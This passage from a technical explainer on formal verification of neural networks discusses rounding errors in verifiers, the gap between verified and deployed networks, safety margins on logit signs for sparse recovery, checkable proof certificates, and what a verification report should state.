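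Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine instances from a competition benchmark whose answers are known, because each network encodes a logical formula that its makers knew to be satisfiable or not. They turned off the attacks that other verifiers normally run first, and allowed five minutes per instance:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
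| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, either | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong verdicts were false proofs. Tsao and Talbot attribute them to rounding, which is plausible because these networks are unusually sensitive to it. A counterexample exists only where every input is exactly 0 or 1, and its output lies exactly on the specification's limit, so even a tiny error in a bound can exclude it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had made no errors on the full benchmark when run with their competition settings.

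JET made no errors, but both of its correct verdicts were counterexamples, so the experiment includes no JET proofs. Tsao and Talbot suggest that its ranges may be too loose, or that the system of constraints grows too quickly with network size. For now, rigorous rounding on a graphics processor is possible but far too slow for most networks.

### The network that actually runs

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves a statement about the network as a mathematical function. The device that runs the network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function. Its results depend on the number format and the order of additions, which can change with the processor, software library and batch size. On parallel hardware, the order can even change between runs.

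*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a guarantee about a network's mathematical function can fail for the deployed network. The paper tested eight well-known verifiers on networks deliberately built to behave differently in different computing environments. Every verifier returned proofs for at least some networks that could behave differently once deployed. Greater numerical precision in the verifier doesn't solve this, because it only makes the statement about the mathematical function more precise.

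Szász and colleagues also proved that bounds computed with one order of additions may not contain the result from another order, even with directed rounding. Finding an order whose bounds hold for all the others is probably hard in general. But if the device always uses the same known order and number format, a verifier that follows them exactly gives a valid bound. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

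The results show what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how often an honestly trained network goes wrong. Such attacks are a serious problem for a user who receives a network and its proof from someone they don't trust. For a team that trains and deploys its own network, the main concern is accidental rounding errors, which a safety margin can handle.

### A margin for the sign of a logit

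A proof for sparse recovery is especially vulnerable to rounding errors if the logits can be close to zero, because the answer depends only on their signs. If the true lower bound on a logit is 0.00000003, an error of 0.0000001 can flip the sign of the computed bound. A certified bound on a power violation is less sensitive, since the same error would barely change it.

Let L be the verifier's computed lower bound on a logit. Suppose rounding makes L too high by at most v and makes the device's logit differ from the exact one by at most d. The exact logit is then at least L − v, and the device's logit is at least L − v − d. If L is greater than v + d, the device gets the right sign on every allowed signal.

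We can estimate d with a standard result from numerical analysis. If a computer adds k products in any order, the error is at most about k·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the limit is 100 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 50 = 0.0003. In a network with several layers, we also have to track how later weights enlarge earlier errors.

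A margin only makes sense for a stated number format. If the total for the whole network is 0.001 and v is no larger, a margin of 0.01 is ample. With 16-bit numbers, however, u is about 0.0005, so the same 100 products could be off by about 2.4, and that margin would be useless.

An existing verifier can prove the margin. To show that a logit is always at least 0.01, a developer subtracts 0.01 from its constant in the last layer and proves that the result is positive. For the "off" properties, the developer adds 0.01 and proves that the result is negative. The stricter properties may need more splitting, and a correct network can fail them if one of its logits comes within 0.01 of zero.

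Bunel and colleagues require only the right sign, so their proofs don't show how much rounding error the networks can tolerate. They could require a margin, because their problem has a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero value. But a margin wouldn't protect against a bug in the verifier, since a faulty bound can be wrong by any amount.

### Proofs that a small checker can confirm

To guard against such bugs, a verifier can output its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. Users then need to trust only the checker.

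Solvers for logical formulas already work this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains the method with a formula of four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The solver's proof must show that no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Its first step adds a new clause, "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. The next step uses this new clause with clauses 3 and 4. Clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false and completes the proof. Because the hints list the clauses in the right order, the checker never has to search. This keeps the checker small enough for people to prove it correct.

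*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof as a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each branching point records a split into cases, and each end point holds a list of numbers that proves its case contains no counterexample.

The numbers in the proof are the weights the checker uses to add up the constraints. In the two-unit network with output z = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, which took one split to prove, h₂ = 4x − 2 when the second unit is on. Adding the constraint h₁ ≥ 4x − 1 to the equation for z then gives z ≥ 1.25, so z can't be zero or negative. The weights here are all 1. Checking weights takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding them took a lot of optimisation. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier no longer matter. It also has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

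Proof size is the main obstacle. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, and the proof grows with the number of splits. A proof with a million end points, each storing 1,000 eight-byte numbers, takes 8 gigabytes, and hard properties can need far more end points.

The method also works only with particular verifiers. Marabou has a version that produces proofs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that such proofs can't test verifiers that work differently. The competition's organisers still don't ask for proofs, and in both 2025 and 2026 they called proofs for "unsat" verdicts a longer-term goal.

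For sparse recovery, a proof could list the final parts of the signal set and the slope of the lower line for each unstable unit. A checker would recompute the bound for each part with safe rounding, then confirm that the parts include every support. This would make the result more trustworthy but wouldn't save time, since checking the bounds would take roughly as long as computing them did. The proofs that took seconds would be a good place to start.

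Even a checked proof covers only the mathematical network and the specification as written. It doesn't show that the device computes the same function, so the margin is still needed.

### What a full report should state

The competition's organisers publish the networks, specifications, time limits, hardware and full results, and they list the exact version of most tools. A report on a single verified solver needs the same details, plus some about the device that will run it. For a sparse recovery network, they might look like this:

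| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Specification | Length 50, exactly five non-zero entries between 0.5 and 1, no noise; every logit at least 0.01 on the correct side of zero |
| Exact network | The file with the final weights and the sensing matrix, and a checksum that matches the file on the device |
| Arithmetic | Number format and rounding in the verifier and on the device; processor, software library and batch size on the device |
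| Tool version | The exact version of the verifier and of any external solver, with all settings and tolerances |
| Time limits | Eight hours per property, and the hardware used |
| Unresolved cases | 98 properties proved, none refuted, two unknown: "off" at positions 12 and 31 |

The report should name the unresolved cases as well as give their percentage. A user can work out from the last row that the proofs fully certify only signals that are non-zero at both position 12 and position 31, which account for 17,296 supports, or 0.8% of the total. The report should also give the best bound and the worst signal found for each unresolved property. A property with a lower bound just below the target may need only a little more computing time, while one with a bound far below it may need a different network.
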